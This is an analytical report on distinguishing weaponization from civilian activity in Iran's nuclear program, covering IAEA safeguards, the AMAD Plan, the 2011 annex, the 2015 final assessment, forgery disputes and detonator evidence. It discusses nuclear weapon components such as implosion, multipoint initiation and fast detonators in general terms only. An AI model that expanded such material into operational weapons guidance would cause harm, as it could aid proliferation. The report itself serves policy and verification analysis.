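# Separating weaponization work from civilian capability building in Iran's nuclear program

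## How a nuclear weapons program differs from a civilian one

Iran has built a nuclear industry of mines, enrichment plants, research reactors and a power station, and its government says all of it is peaceful. In 1970 the country ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. The treaty also requires them to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Iran reached its inspection agreement in 1974, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that the government had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA.

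After that disclosure, inspectors sought to determine whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material and whether Iranian organizations had also worked on a bomb. The IAEA called the second issue "possible military dimensions." Iran denies any such work. The IAEA published its conclusions on the issue in December 2015, but Iranian files that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018 have since cast doubt on parts of them.

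### Two halves of the work

A state that wants a nuclear weapon first needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. It then has to turn that material into a usable weapon, a step called weaponization. This includes work on the weapon's design, its explosives, and the means of starting the chain reaction, as well as testing the device and fitting it to a missile.

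Making fissile material for weapons looks like a civilian industry because both use the same plants. Gas centrifuges spin a uranium gas at high speed to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. They can produce low-enriched uranium for power reactors and, with further enrichment, the highly enriched uranium used in weapons. Some reactors also run on highly enriched uranium, so even that is not proof of a weapon. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical process called reprocessing extracts it from the spent fuel. Iran said the reactor it was building at Arak was for medical isotopes, but the reactor's spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. The Congressional Research Service knows of no evidence, however, that Iran has had a reprocessing plant, and the IAEA concentrated on the uranium route.

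Weaponization has little in common with a power industry. The device that concerned the IAEA was an implosion weapon, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until a chain reaction can take hold. A power station has no use for such a device, but some of the underlying science overlaps with other fields. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), whose annex sets out twelve areas of concern, lists Iranian university papers on how neutrons travel through matter and how explosives detonate. It acknowledges that such studies are common in reactor physics and in research on conventional munitions.

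Weaponization research can also be done on a smaller scale than enrichment. The enrichment plant at Natanz held about 8,000 centrifuges in late 2011. The research can fit into workshops, laboratories and a test range, most of which a country with an arms industry already has.

### Three classes of activity

The IAEA wrote that some of the activities in the 2011 annex had both civilian and military applications, while others were specific to nuclear weapons. Ordinary civilian work is a third class.

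Running the power reactor at Bushehr is civilian work. Inspectors who went there in October 2011 found the reactor operating, and they could check by counting whether the fuel's location matched the records.

Shopping for a high-speed camera is dual-use, meaning that it could serve a weapon and also has real civilian or conventional military uses. Such cameras record fast experiments, including the explosive tests a weapons designer would run. The IAEA had identified an Iranian inquiry about one. When inspectors raised it again in September 2015, Iran confirmed the inquiry, said the camera had been for a conventional purpose, and said it had never bought it, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). No examination of the camera could show which purpose the buyer had in mind. (Enrichment is dual-use by the same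 definition, but there inspectors at least have material to measure.)

Calculating how the core of a nuclear device behaves under compression has no plausible purpose other than making a weapon. Member states told the IAEA that Iran had done such modeling in 2008 and 2009, and the agency wrote in its 2011 annex that it could not see any use for the work other than a nuclear weapon. Iran responded that nobody in the country had ever done such calculations.

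Whether an activity is dual-use or weapons-specific determines what an inspector still has to prove. If it is dual-use, both sides may agree on what happened but disagree about why, so the inspector needs evidence of purpose, such as who placed the order, when, and what else the same people were working on. A weapons-specific activity has no innocent purpose, so the dispute is over whether the work took place and whether the documents describing it are genuine. Iran's answers fit this pattern, since it offered an explanation for the camera but flatly denied the calculations.

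A buyer's purpose is easier to judge from several purchases than from one. People associated with Iran's alleged weapons program bought or tried to buy fast electronic switches, cameras, neutron sources, radiation detectors and training courses. The IAEA accepted that these had civilian uses, but it was concerned because they would also be useful for a weapon and the buyers were connected to one organization.

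### What inspectors can and cannot see

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting, inspection and monitoring of nuclear material under agreements with states. Under a comprehensive agreement such as Iran's, the government declares its full inventory of certain nuclear materials and all related facilities. Inspectors check each facility's records against the state's reports and verify the stock. They also attach tamper-proof seals, install cameras that record between visits, and take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared material. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes the aim as detecting in good time any diversion of significant quantities to weapons, and deterring diversion through the risk of early discovery.

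Routine inspections under such an agreement cover only the points through which nuclear material should flow, according to the IAEA's overview of the system. In practice, inspectors see what the government has declared.

The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gives the agency more information and access. A state that applies it provides information on its entire nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, along with related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours', and can take samples outside declared locations. Iran signed its Protocol in December 2003 and never ratified it, but applied the terms voluntarily until February 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021.

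In 2011, when Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol, the IAEA could verify that Iran had not diverted its declared nuclear material, but it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. Today it can do neither. The Congressional Research Service reports that inspectors have carried out almost no safeguards work in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked the country on February 28, 2026.

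Even with the Protocol in force, the inspection system is built around nuclear material. Computer modeling uses none, and an explosive test can use an inert substitute for uranium, which leaves inspectors no stock to weigh and no uranium particles to find. In 2008 the IAEA told its board that it had not detected any use of nuclear material in the weapons studies attributed to Iran. That finding was equally consistent with no studies having taken place and with studies that avoided nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, said in 2005 that it had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization." Inspectors may ask to visit places where no nuclear material is present, but member states disagree about how far that right extends.

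*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, reviewed what outsiders knew about Iran's program before Israel seized its nuclear files. Inspectors and intelligence agencies had between them uncovered nearly all of Iran's efforts to produce fissile material, but they had missed a major weaponization facility. The files also pointed to extensive practice with substitute metals, apparently chosen to avoid leaving detectable uranium behind.

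### The AMAD Plan

The IAEA calls Iran's organized weapons effort the AMAD Plan. Its information about the Plan came largely from member states, especially the "alleged studies" documentation, more than a thousand pages that one state supplied. The nuclear archive, a set of files seized in 2018, later added a great deal.

According to the IAEA, the effort grew out of the Physics Research Centre, which Iran set up in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. Iran described the center as a defensive body that prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents and gave the Ministry of Defense scientific advice. It said this work ended in 1998. Iran completely cleared the site in late 2003 and early 2004, and said it did so to return the land to the municipality.

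Stein's *Concentric Circles* (2014) traced the center's early purchasing to Sharif University, the only Iranian university that had kept the core of its physics faculty after the 1979 revolution. Stein conceded that the equipment might have been meant for the university's physics department. He also suspected that strict secrecy within the effort kept many of the researchers from knowing what their calculations were for. If so, a scientist could tell an inspector in good faith that the work was academic.

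By the late 1990s or early 2000s the AMAD Plan had absorbed the center's activities. Its executive officer was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who ran it through a bureau called the Orchid Office, possibly after a Tehran street where the Plan had premises. Most of the work appears to date from 2002 and 2003. Three of its projects correspond to the stages of making a weapon:

- Project 5 was to supply uranium. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *New Information about Iran's Production of Uranium Hexafluoride under the Amad Plan*, describe its task as providing the gas for a military enrichment plant, separate from the civilian ones.
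- Project 110 was to develop the warhead. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Key Missing Piece of the Amad Puzzle* defines its product as the contents of a spherical warhead payload.
- Project 111 was to fit that payload into the nose section of the Shahab 3, a ballistic missile.

The connection between the projects is important evidence because, seen separately, Project 5 could look like an undeclared uranium venture and Project 111 like work on a conventional warhead. In May 2008 the IAEA could not show Iran that the two were connected. It later saw documents that linked them, and therefore linked nuclear material to a new missile payload.

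Albright, Heinonen and Stricker's *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports, from the archive, that the Amad Plan was to build five nuclear warheads for missiles and prepare for a possible underground test. *Iranian Pathway to a Nuclear Weapon under the Amad Plan* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Institute for Science and International Security, gives early 2004 as the deadline for all of this. That date looks unrealistic, because Iran had hardly any centrifuges running when the halt came in late 2003. Arnold and colleagues found it puzzling that Iran's leaders had committed to a weapon with no clear route to the fissile material. One document shows money set aside to buy highly enriched uranium abroad, which may partly explain this.

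The Harvard group also saw a document recording a senior committee's approval of the plan. The document did not list the committee's members, who at the time included President Mohammad Khatami, Defense Minister Ali Shamkhani, and Hassan Rouhani, a security official who later became president. The group acknowledged that Israeli officials had briefed it and shown it only selected papers, and that it had neither a Farsi speaker nor an expert in authentication. It still judged the archive genuine because the material was so detailed and matched public records so well.

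After the halt, Fakhrizadeh kept the leading role through a series of new organizations. The first was the Section for Advanced Development Applications and Technologies (SADAT), which had at least seven research centers and reported to the Ministry of Defense. In mid-2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran and merged the SADAT centers into it. In February 2011 he moved to a neighboring site to lead the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Farsi initials). Israeli officials, rather than the archive, were the source for the estimate Arnold and colleagues report that about 70 percent of the AMAD staff ended up at SPND. The estimate is good evidence that Iran kept the expertise together, but weaker evidence about what those people were doing, since a defense ministry has other reasons to keep its physicists.

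Iran denies having had a nuclear weapons program. In August 2015 it told the IAEA that there had been no coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive, and that neither the AMAD Plan nor the Orchid Office had existed as part of one. But in the same round of talks it confirmed a significant proportion of what the agency knew about the organizations involved, so the main dispute was over their purpose. The IAEA concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure "suitable for the coordination" of weapons-relevant work and had carried out a range of such work as a coordinated effort.

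Iran's mission to the United Nations has also rejected the archive, calling the idea that Iran would leave sensitive files in a Tehran warehouse "laughably absurd." *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that Shamkhani said on Iranian television in October 2025 that he would support developing a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defense minister. Taken at face value, the remark implies that he did not support one at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's approval.

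### Chronology, 2002 to 2015

The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service and the IAEA.

- **August 2002:** An exile group reveals undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran.
- **October 2003:** Iran promises the IAEA full disclosure of its nuclear activities.
- **Late 2003:** Senior Iranian officials order a halt to the AMAD Plan, according to information from member states.
- **December 2003:** Iran signs the Additional Protocol.
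- **2005:** The IAEA learns of the alleged studies documentation. In September its board finds Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement.
- **February 2006:** The board reports Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran stops applying the Protocol.
- **August 2007:** Iran and the IAEA agree on a work plan for the open questions.
- **May 2008:** Iran submits a 117-page reply that dismisses the weapons allegations as resting on forged documents and fabricated data.
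- **November 2011:** The IAEA issues the annex with its twelve areas of concern.
- **January 2012 to May 2013:** Ten rounds of talks on how to resolve them produce no agreement.
- **November 2013:** Iran and the IAEA sign a Framework for Cooperation.
- **July 2015:** Iran concludes the nuclear deal with six powers and agrees with the IAEA on a road map for settling the remaining questions by the end of the year.
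- **December 2015:** The IAEA issues its final assessment, and its board closes its consideration of the matter.

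## The IAEA's 2011 annex and 2015 final assessment

In November 2011 the IAEA published a fourteen-page annex setting out its full case that Iran had worked on a weapon. It gave its judgment on that case four years later. Much of the annex's material had already appeared piecemeal in earlier reports. Christopher Hobbs, a physicist at King's College London, thought the agency's approach had changed more than its evidence. Under Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei as director general, the agency seemed more willing to pursue signs of military work and publish them.

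### Where the information came from

The agency's analysts work from indicators, which are signs that a particular nuclear process exists or is under development. Their main source on the AMAD Plan, the alleged studies documentation, consisted of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. The IAEA thought the working-level letters looked like the daily paperwork of a formal program. Its staff met several times with the member state that had supplied the documents, questioned it about the forensic checks it had made, and asked for more information about the underlying sources. The annex describes no forensic tests by the agency itself.

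More than ten member states supplied other information, including procurement and financial records, details of foreign travel by people said to be involved, safety paperwork, and documents on how to make certain explosive components. Some of it concerned activities well beyond those in the alleged studies.

The agency also gathered evidence itself. It searched the scientific literature, obtained commercial satellite images and used its inspection results. Its staff interviewed people with direct knowledge, including a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran and a leading figure in the clandestine network that had helped Iran build centrifuges.

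Iran also supplied some of the information. It had confirmed some of the people, places and organizations named in the alleged studies and admitted contacts with the supply network in 1987 and the early 1990s. It had also told the agency that it had developed fast-acting detonators for civilian and conventional military purposes.

### The test of credibility

The agency then checked whether the information was consistent in its technical content, the people and organizations involved, and the dates. It also compared the information with what it already knew about Iran's nuclear program and its history. On that basis, it judged the information to be "overall, credible."

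In one example of technical consistency, a member state described an explosives experiment whose charge matched the size of the payload that engineers in the alleged studies were trying to fit into a missile. The match supports the two accounts much more strongly if they came from independent sources than if one government supplied both. The annex does not identify the government behind either account.

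The word "overall" allowed for mistakes in particular items, and by 2015 the IAEA had corrected a few. It had concluded that one sign of work on neutron sources was weaker than it had thought, that it had misdescribed the location of a large explosives experiment, and that an apparent gap in Iran's uranium accounts fell within measurement error. None of these corrections changed its general judgment.

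The 2011 report says in one sentence that some activities had civilian uses while others were specific to nuclear weapons. The agency did not sort the twelve areas into two lists, and a single area could contain both kinds of work. In 2015, the agency described the computer modeling as having several possible applications, only some of them exclusive to a nuclear device. Where work was not specific to weapons, the case rested on the combined weight of many dual-use findings, which might be significant together even though each means little alone.

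### How much three findings are worth

How strongly several dual-use purchases suggest a weapons program depends on whether they are independent. In a hypothetical case, an inspector starts with a 20 percent probability (odds of 1 to 4) that a country has a weapons program, then learns of three such purchases, each three times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't.

If the findings are independent, the inspector multiplies the odds by three for each of them:

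1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4

Odds of 27 to 4 are a probability of 27/31, or about 87 percent.

Now suppose that all three findings come from one document. If the document is a forgery, all three are probably false together, so the second and third add nothing to the first. The inspector may multiply only once:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent. With the same three findings, the inspector is fairly confident that there is a program in one case and still thinks it less likely than not in the other.

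Purchases are "independent" here if, once we know whether there is a program, learning of one does not make the others more likely. Real evidence usually falls between the extremes. If the second and third findings each raise the odds by half instead of tripling them, the resulting probability is about 63 percent.

The IAEA described its sources as independent, but outsiders cannot check this because it did not name the states that supplied the information. Several governments may have passed on reports from a single intelligence service. Iran's confirmation of names and places adds only limited support, since a competent forger would use real ones. Satellite images and the foreign expert's publications provide better independent support because they did not depend on any government's claims.

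The sourcing was least independent for the years after 2003. Slavin (2011), reporting on the day the annex came out, noted that the information on later neutron initiator work came from a single unnamed state, and the information on the modeling of a nuclear device in 2008 and 2009 came from two. The agency had acknowledged that it understood this period less well because it had less information. In *Building on the Opportunity of the IAEA Report on Iran*, Olli Heinonen (2011), the agency's former head of safeguards, took the annex to mean that military work "probably" continued, whereas the agency had written only that some activities "may still be ongoing."

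### The forgery dispute

If the alleged studies documents were forged, the agency would lose most of its detail about the AMAD Plan. ElBaradei and some of his advisers at first doubted that the papers were authentic, according to LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. The papers gained credibility in early 2008, when new information appeared to corroborate them. The article calls the timing suspicious because ElBaradei was then close to clearing the agency's last open questions about Iran and several Western governments were furious about it, which is a motive for fabrication but not evidence of it. By 2009 an internal agency paper, excerpted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2009), described the information as coming from multiple sources and "generally consistent."

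The agency showed Iran material from the documentation between February and May 2008. Iran's 117-page reply focused on defects of form and format. Iran also argued that because the files were electronic, anyone could have manipulated them, and that they would have been easy to fabricate. It dismissed the papers on a warhead firing system as "an animation game." But at a meeting in Tehran that May, Iranian officials agreed that the missile payload information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons program. The main issue with the payload information was therefore whether it was authentic.

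Gareth Porter, an investigative historian and journalist, made the most developed case for forgery. In a 2009 article for Common Dreams, he objected that the documents lacked security markings and seals, and that this did not seem to trouble the IAEA. In 2003, the IAEA had exposed forged papers about uranium from Niger by comparing their form, contents and signatures with other correspondence. Porter also reported that Iran had given the IAEA evidence of tampering with a letter of May 2003. Handwritten notes on the letter supposedly tied a private Iranian contractor to the weapons studies, but Iran maintained that an outside agency had added them.

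The IAEA answered the forgery charge in general terms, writing in 2011 that forgery was unlikely because the documentation was so large and the work in it so comprehensive and complex. Six engineering groups had supposedly produced the missile reports, and the agency found these consistent with each other and with other information. This is a good argument against a lone forger, but it is weaker against an intelligence service with time, money and engineers, which is what Iran had in mind. The missing markings are not decisive either. Exposing the Niger papers as forgeries involved comparing them with genuine documents of the same type, and only Iran could have supplied such documents for a secret Iranian military project.

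Porter's most specific objection, in *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead* (2010), was that the drawings depicted a nose section that Iran's missile engineers had already abandoned for a better one. In an interview that Porter described on Truthout, Heinonen replied that the group behind the drawings worked with Fakhrizadeh and "was not working with the missile program." That could explain the outdated design, although it is odd for people designing a warhead not to consult the people building the missile.

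The alleged studies also described a chemical process for uranium that the agency judged in 2015 to be flawed and inferior to what Iran already had in its civilian program. Iran took this as a sign of forgery. A secretive military team cut off from the country's better engineers might have made both mistakes, but so might a foreign forger with outdated information, so the errors do little to show whether the documents are genuine.

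Two later developments support the authenticity of the alleged studies documents. In October 2015 agency staff visited two workshops that appear in the documents and that Iran had earlier refused to let them see. Both matched the descriptions. This shows that whoever wrote the documents knew the workshops, but not that anyone made warhead parts there. The nuclear archive also describes the same plan and projects. Iran cannot consistently call the earlier documents fabrications while accepting the archive, and it rejects both.

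### The 2015 road map

Under the 2013 Framework for Cooperation, Iran agreed to eighteen practical measures. Fifteen concerned its declared nuclear program, and Iran completed all of them before the end of 2014. The other three concerned possible military dimensions, and Iran had completed one of them by July 2015.

The road map, signed on July 14, 2015, the same day as the nuclear deal, put all twelve areas on a timetable. Two separate arrangements accompanied it, one on the twelve areas and one on the military site at Parchin. The process had five steps:

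1. Iran gave the agency written explanations and related documents on August 15.
2. The agency replied on September 8 with questions about ambiguities. For each area it listed the indicators from the annex, reviewed what it had learned since 2011, and asked for clarification.
3. Experts from the two sides met in Iran on seven days in September and October. Agency staff also visited particular locations, and Amano went to Parchin himself on September 20.
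4. The two sides held a final technical meeting in Vienna on November 24.
5. Amano sent the final assessment to the agency's board on December 2, for a decision on December 15.

The road map required Iran to provide explanations but set no standard for how good they had to be. The IAEA could therefore report that both sides had carried out every activity on schedule, even though it found several of Iran's answers incomplete or inconsistent with its own information.

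### The verdicts

The table gives the agency's conclusion on each area in the order of the 2011 annex.

| Area of concern | Verdict in December 2015 |
|---|---|
| 1. Program management | A structure suitable for coordinating weapons-relevant work existed before the end of 2003 |
| 2. Procurement | No new information since 2011 |
| 3. Nuclear material | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared retrospectively |
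| 4. Nuclear components | No activity directly traceable to the supply network's weapon design information or its document on uranium metal |
| 5. Detonators | Relevant to a nuclear device, with growing civilian and conventional uses |
| 6. Initiation of high explosives | Relevant to a nuclear device and to a small number of other uses |
| 7. Explosive tests on simulated cores | Evidence does not support Iran's account of the Parchin building; Iran's alterations seriously undermined verification |
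| 8. Modeling and calculations | Iran modeled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, in incomplete and fragmented work |
| 9. Neutron initiator | No separate conclusion |
| 10. Preparing a nuclear test | No new information since 2011 |
| 11. Fitting a payload to a missile | Two workshops exist as described; no other new information |
| 12. Fuzing, arming and firing | No new information since 2011 |

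By its 2015 assessment, the IAEA had learned nothing new since 2011 about areas 2, 10 and 12, and in area 11 it had learned only about the workshops. Only on modeling did it conclude outright that Iran had done something specific to a nuclear weapon. On detonators and explosives, it described what the technology could do but left open what Iran wanted it for.

In its 2015 final assessment, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. It also concluded that some activities took place after 2003, but not as part of a coordinated effort, and that none of the work went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain relevant technical skills and capabilities. The agency found no credible indications of such activities after 2009, and none that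 Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with any of this work.

The phrase "relevant to" is weaker than many accounts of the report suggest. Davenport (2016), in *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work*, said the agency reported that Iran had "pursued a nuclear weapons program" before 2003. The agency's own conclusion was more guarded, since work can be relevant to a weapon without having one as its purpose. Davenport's reading is still a reasonable inference from the agency's findings, because it is hard to think of a civilian or conventional project that would need the detonators, the device modeling and the missile studies under one management.

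In 2011 the agency thought some weaponization work might still be going on, but by 2015 it had no credible sign of any after 2009. This finding is reassuring only to the extent that the agency would have noticed such work, and it had already acknowledged how little it knew about the period after 2003.

### Iran's reply

Iran responded with its own assessment on January 7, 2016, as the road map allowed. The agency circulated the text as INFCIRC/893, in French under the title *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente* (2016). Iran listed eleven points on which it thought the agency had confirmed its position, including the absence of diverted nuclear material and the civilian uses of detonators. It "categorically" denied that any organizational structure or coordinated effort had existed, before or after 2003. If the agency meant research on dual-use technologies, Iran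 wrote, that research had "always been for peaceful civilian or conventional military uses," as quoted in English by The Jakarta Post (2016). It added that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had never prohibited such research.

Iran repeated the forgery charge and cited Operation Merlin, a CIA operation, as proof that foreign agencies had falsified documents to incriminate it. It also quoted the IAEA selectively. The IAEA had changed its description of where the large explosives experiment took place, from "the region of" Marivan to a location called "Marivan." Iran quoted only the part that ruled out "the region of Marivan" and presented it as confirmation that no experiment had ever taken place in the region. The IAEA still held that the experiment had happened.

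### Robert Kelley's criticisms

The most detailed technical criticism came from Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer who had worked in US weapons laboratories and then as a director at the IAEA. In an article that the Swedish institute SIPRI republished, Kelley accepted that Iran had once had a weapons program and suspected that it might still have one. But he objected that the annex contained very little evidence of a continuing program. He counted only three items that dated from after 2003, two of them attributed only to unnamed member states.

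The third, a project on neutron sources, reminded Kelley of a two-page paper that the agency had received in 2009. ElBaradei had rejected that paper because it had no chain of custody, clear source or markings, and because its stylistic errors suggested that the author was not a native Farsi speaker. Kelley objected that Amano had reported the same alleged project without mentioning those doubts. In 2015 the IAEA described the project again, citing information from a member state, but it gave no conclusion about the project and did not answer Kelley's objection.

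When the final assessment came out, Kelley returned to the question of sources in *IAEA: Most PMD Claims Groundless* (PMD stands for possible military dimensions). He complained that the agency had never explained how it tested what anonymous and possibly hostile governments told it. The agency had detected forgeries about Iraq, but he saw no sign that it had applied that experience to Iran. The agency came closest to answering in 2011, when it described questioning the supplier and checking for consistency. In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2015), Amano said that the agency had set out its methods and information, and that the assessment was "factual, technically sound and balanced." Neither answer explains how the agency checked any particular item, so this part of Kelley's criticism stands.

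He also noticed several unexplained changes. The agency had revised its wording on Marivan without giving a reason, and it had turned down an Iranian invitation to go there. It had dropped a reference to tungsten, a metal that Kelley considered a poor stand-in for uranium in explosive tests. And Kelley (2015), in *Cutting Through the Fog on ‘Possible Military Dimensions’ to Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, doubted that the explosives chamber at Parchin had ever existed, a point on which the agency held firm and cited new satellite images. (Porter's criticism of the final assessment, on Truthout, relies on Kelley for the Parchin evidence, so the two men do not count as separate witnesses there.)

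Kelley was wrong to call it a new allegation that weapons-related work had continued as late as 2009. The 2011 annex had already reported modeling in 2008 and 2009, and Kelley had discussed it in his earlier article. It is fair, however, to question the agency's move from reporting the claim to endorsing it.

### Closing the file

The board closed its consideration of the matter with a resolution on December 15, 2015. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reported that the board also agreed to terminate its earlier resolutions on Iran once the agency had verified that Iran had taken the steps the nuclear deal required. Amano had acknowledged to the board that the agency could not reconstruct every detail of Iran's past work, but he thought it had clarified enough for "an assessment of the whole picture."

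Critics thought the final assessment left too many gaps. Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* objected that on many questions Iran had offered nothing new, issued unexplained denials, or given accounts that other information contradicted. For most of the twelve areas, the agency had only restated its 2011 evidence. Two weeks before the vote, Shamkhani, by then secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran would not implement the nuclear deal unless the file was closed. The warning gave governments that wanted the deal's limits on enrichment a strong reason to accept an incomplete answer about the past. Associated Press' *Iran disputes UN finding that it worked on nuclear arms* (2016) described both sides as eager to move on and noted that some questions might now never be resolved.

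Kelley also thought the concerns from 2011 remained unresolved, but he considered it reasonable to close the file because the agency had failed to justify its accusations in four years. He added that closing it did not mean concluding that Iran had done no weapons work.

Closing the item did not end Iran's duty to account for its nuclear material. Heinonen (2015) pointed out in *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program* that the agency still could not exclude undeclared material in Iran, and he thought the agency's report was very unlikely to be the last word. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) recounts that the agency opened a major new investigation in 2019. In May 2025, the agency connected undeclared nuclear activities at some of the sites it investigated to weapons-relevant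 work before 2003. Iran protested that the agency was trying to reopen the closed file. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* disputed this objection because Iran had still not accounted for all the nuclear material used in the earlier work.

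## Detonators and multipoint initiation

An exploding bridgewire detonator is an electrical detonator that fires very fast and is hard to set off by accident. Multipoint initiation sets off an explosive charge at many points at once. Both are useful in an implosion weapon, where the explosives have to squeeze the core evenly. But the detonators also have uses in oil and gas drilling, as the Arms Control Association has noted, and arms makers can use both technologies in conventional munitions.

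Iran never denied making the detonators, and in 2008 it gave the IAEA a paper about them that two Iranian researchers had presented at a 2005 conference. This counts somewhat in Iran's favor, because a secret weapons team would be unlikely to present its work at conferences. However, the researchers' affiliations included Malek Ashtar University, which Fakhrizadeh later headed.

Iran did not explain in 2008 why it needed such detonators. It gave the agency a foreign document describing a civilian application, but this showed only that such applications exist. Iran gave its own reasons in 2014. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Provides Detonator Details to IAEA* describes that exchange as the first technical one on possible weapons work since 2008.

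### Safer detonators

Iran's first explanation was that its Ministry of Defense had decided in December 2000 to make certain operations with conventional explosives safer. It said an industrial group connected to the ministry did some preliminary work, then began a further effort in 2002, which succeeded. Iran also showed the agency a video of experiments, which it said were linked to its aerospace industry.

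The IAEA could check part of this account, because accidents that prompted the project should have happened at the right time and been related to detonators. Iran listed five accidents on May 20, 2014, but the IAEA found that they did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the detonator program. In October 2015, Iran provided a table of six more. Iran said all six had happened in the right period and involved explosives, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator.

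Up to five accidents on the second list might fit the explanation, so the agency did not refute it. But Iran had almost a year and a half to find better examples, and the agency reported no independent confirmation of them.

Even a perfect list would have settled little, because a weapons team also wants explosives that do not go off by accident. The IAEA describes safe, fast-acting detonators as an integral part of developing an implosion device. Safety is also a poor explanation for equipment that fires several detonators almost simultaneously, the capability that most concerned the agency. In its final assessment, the agency noted that Iran had still not explained the 2000–2003 activities attributed to it.

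### Oil and gas wells

At the same meeting in May 2014, Iran said that its oil and gas industry had identified a need for the detonators around 2007, for severing devices used deep in boreholes. It presented results from a few tests in which detonators had fired together. Iran said it had suspended the industry's requirement in 2008 because of the IAEA's interest in the detonators, and that work on single detonators for the industry began in 2013.

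The agency judged this use "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices," and Amano repeated the phrase in Tehran that August, in remarks published by the IAEA (2014). The agency accepted that drilling companies use detonators this way, without saying that Iran developed them for drilling. By Iran's own dates, drilling could not have been the reason, because the industry identified its need about five years after the main development work began.

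Iran nevertheless treated the finding as an acquittal. Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA wrote in *Communication Dated 19 September 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2014) that it had proved the detonators "have been developed for the civilian applications in oil and gas industry" and that the issue "is closed now." The claim of civilian development is hard to reconcile with Iran's statement to the agency a few months earlier that the project had started in the Ministry of Defense as a safety measure.

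The agency also had information that Iran had tested whether its firing equipment would work over a long distance, with a test device down a deep shaft. It saw this as possible preparation for a nuclear test. A drilling company might run a similar test for a charge in a well, but the agency's information dated the test preparations to 2002 and 2003, before the oil industry's stated need.

### Conventional munitions

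Iran's account of multipoint initiation changed more. A member state had told the IAEA that Iran had information on a particular design concept. The agency independently confirmed the concept's existence and origin, and nuclear-weapon states said that some known nuclear devices use it, but none of this confirmed that Iran had it. The same member state said that Iran used the concept in at least one large experiment in 2003, on a hemispherical explosive charge. In May 2008, Iran replied that it could not understand the subject and had done no such work.

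In 2015 Iran said that it had had a conventional military requirement for multipoint initiation since the mid-1990s and had begun putting the project into operation in 2007. This can be reconciled with its 2008 denial if that denial covered only work on hemispherical charges, which Iran still denied in 2015. But it is odd that Iran found the subject incomprehensible about a decade after its military first wanted the technology.

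On September 30, 2015, Iran showed the agency's experts examples of the device it had developed for munitions, including several it had filled with explosives and fired. Iran said it had tested the device by trial, without defining a specification and with only limited measurements. It also mentioned another version for an unspecified conventional military purpose.

The demonstration is fairly good evidence that the munitions project was real, but much weaker evidence that Iran had never done anything else with the technology. The project Iran described went into operation four years after the alleged experiment, and the agency had no specification to compare the device with.

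### The foreign expert

The IAEA also wrote in 2011 that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran develop both the initiation system and the method of monitoring the experiments. The agency did not name him, but the press identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory. The agency confirmed in three separate ways, including by asking him, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. Iran confirmed his presence until 2001 and said he had come to help produce nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions and are used in polishing and lubricants.

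Danilenko gave RFE/RL a similar account. He said he had approached the Iranian embassy in 1995, when he needed work, and the Iranians had asked him for lectures on making diamonds with explosives. He added that he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics" and that Iran would not have let him leave so freely if he had known its secrets.

Porter (2011), in *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons*, described Danilenko as one of the world's leading nanodiamond specialists and not a weapons scientist. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, replied that the published record ties him to explosives research that was important to Soviet weapons. Both descriptions seem partly right, because the nanodiamond work began in the weapons laboratory, where Danilenko belonged to the group that pioneered it in the early 1960s. He was a diamond specialist who had learned the subject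 among people who designed bombs. His remark about nuclear physics does not help his case much, because the agency was concerned about explosives.

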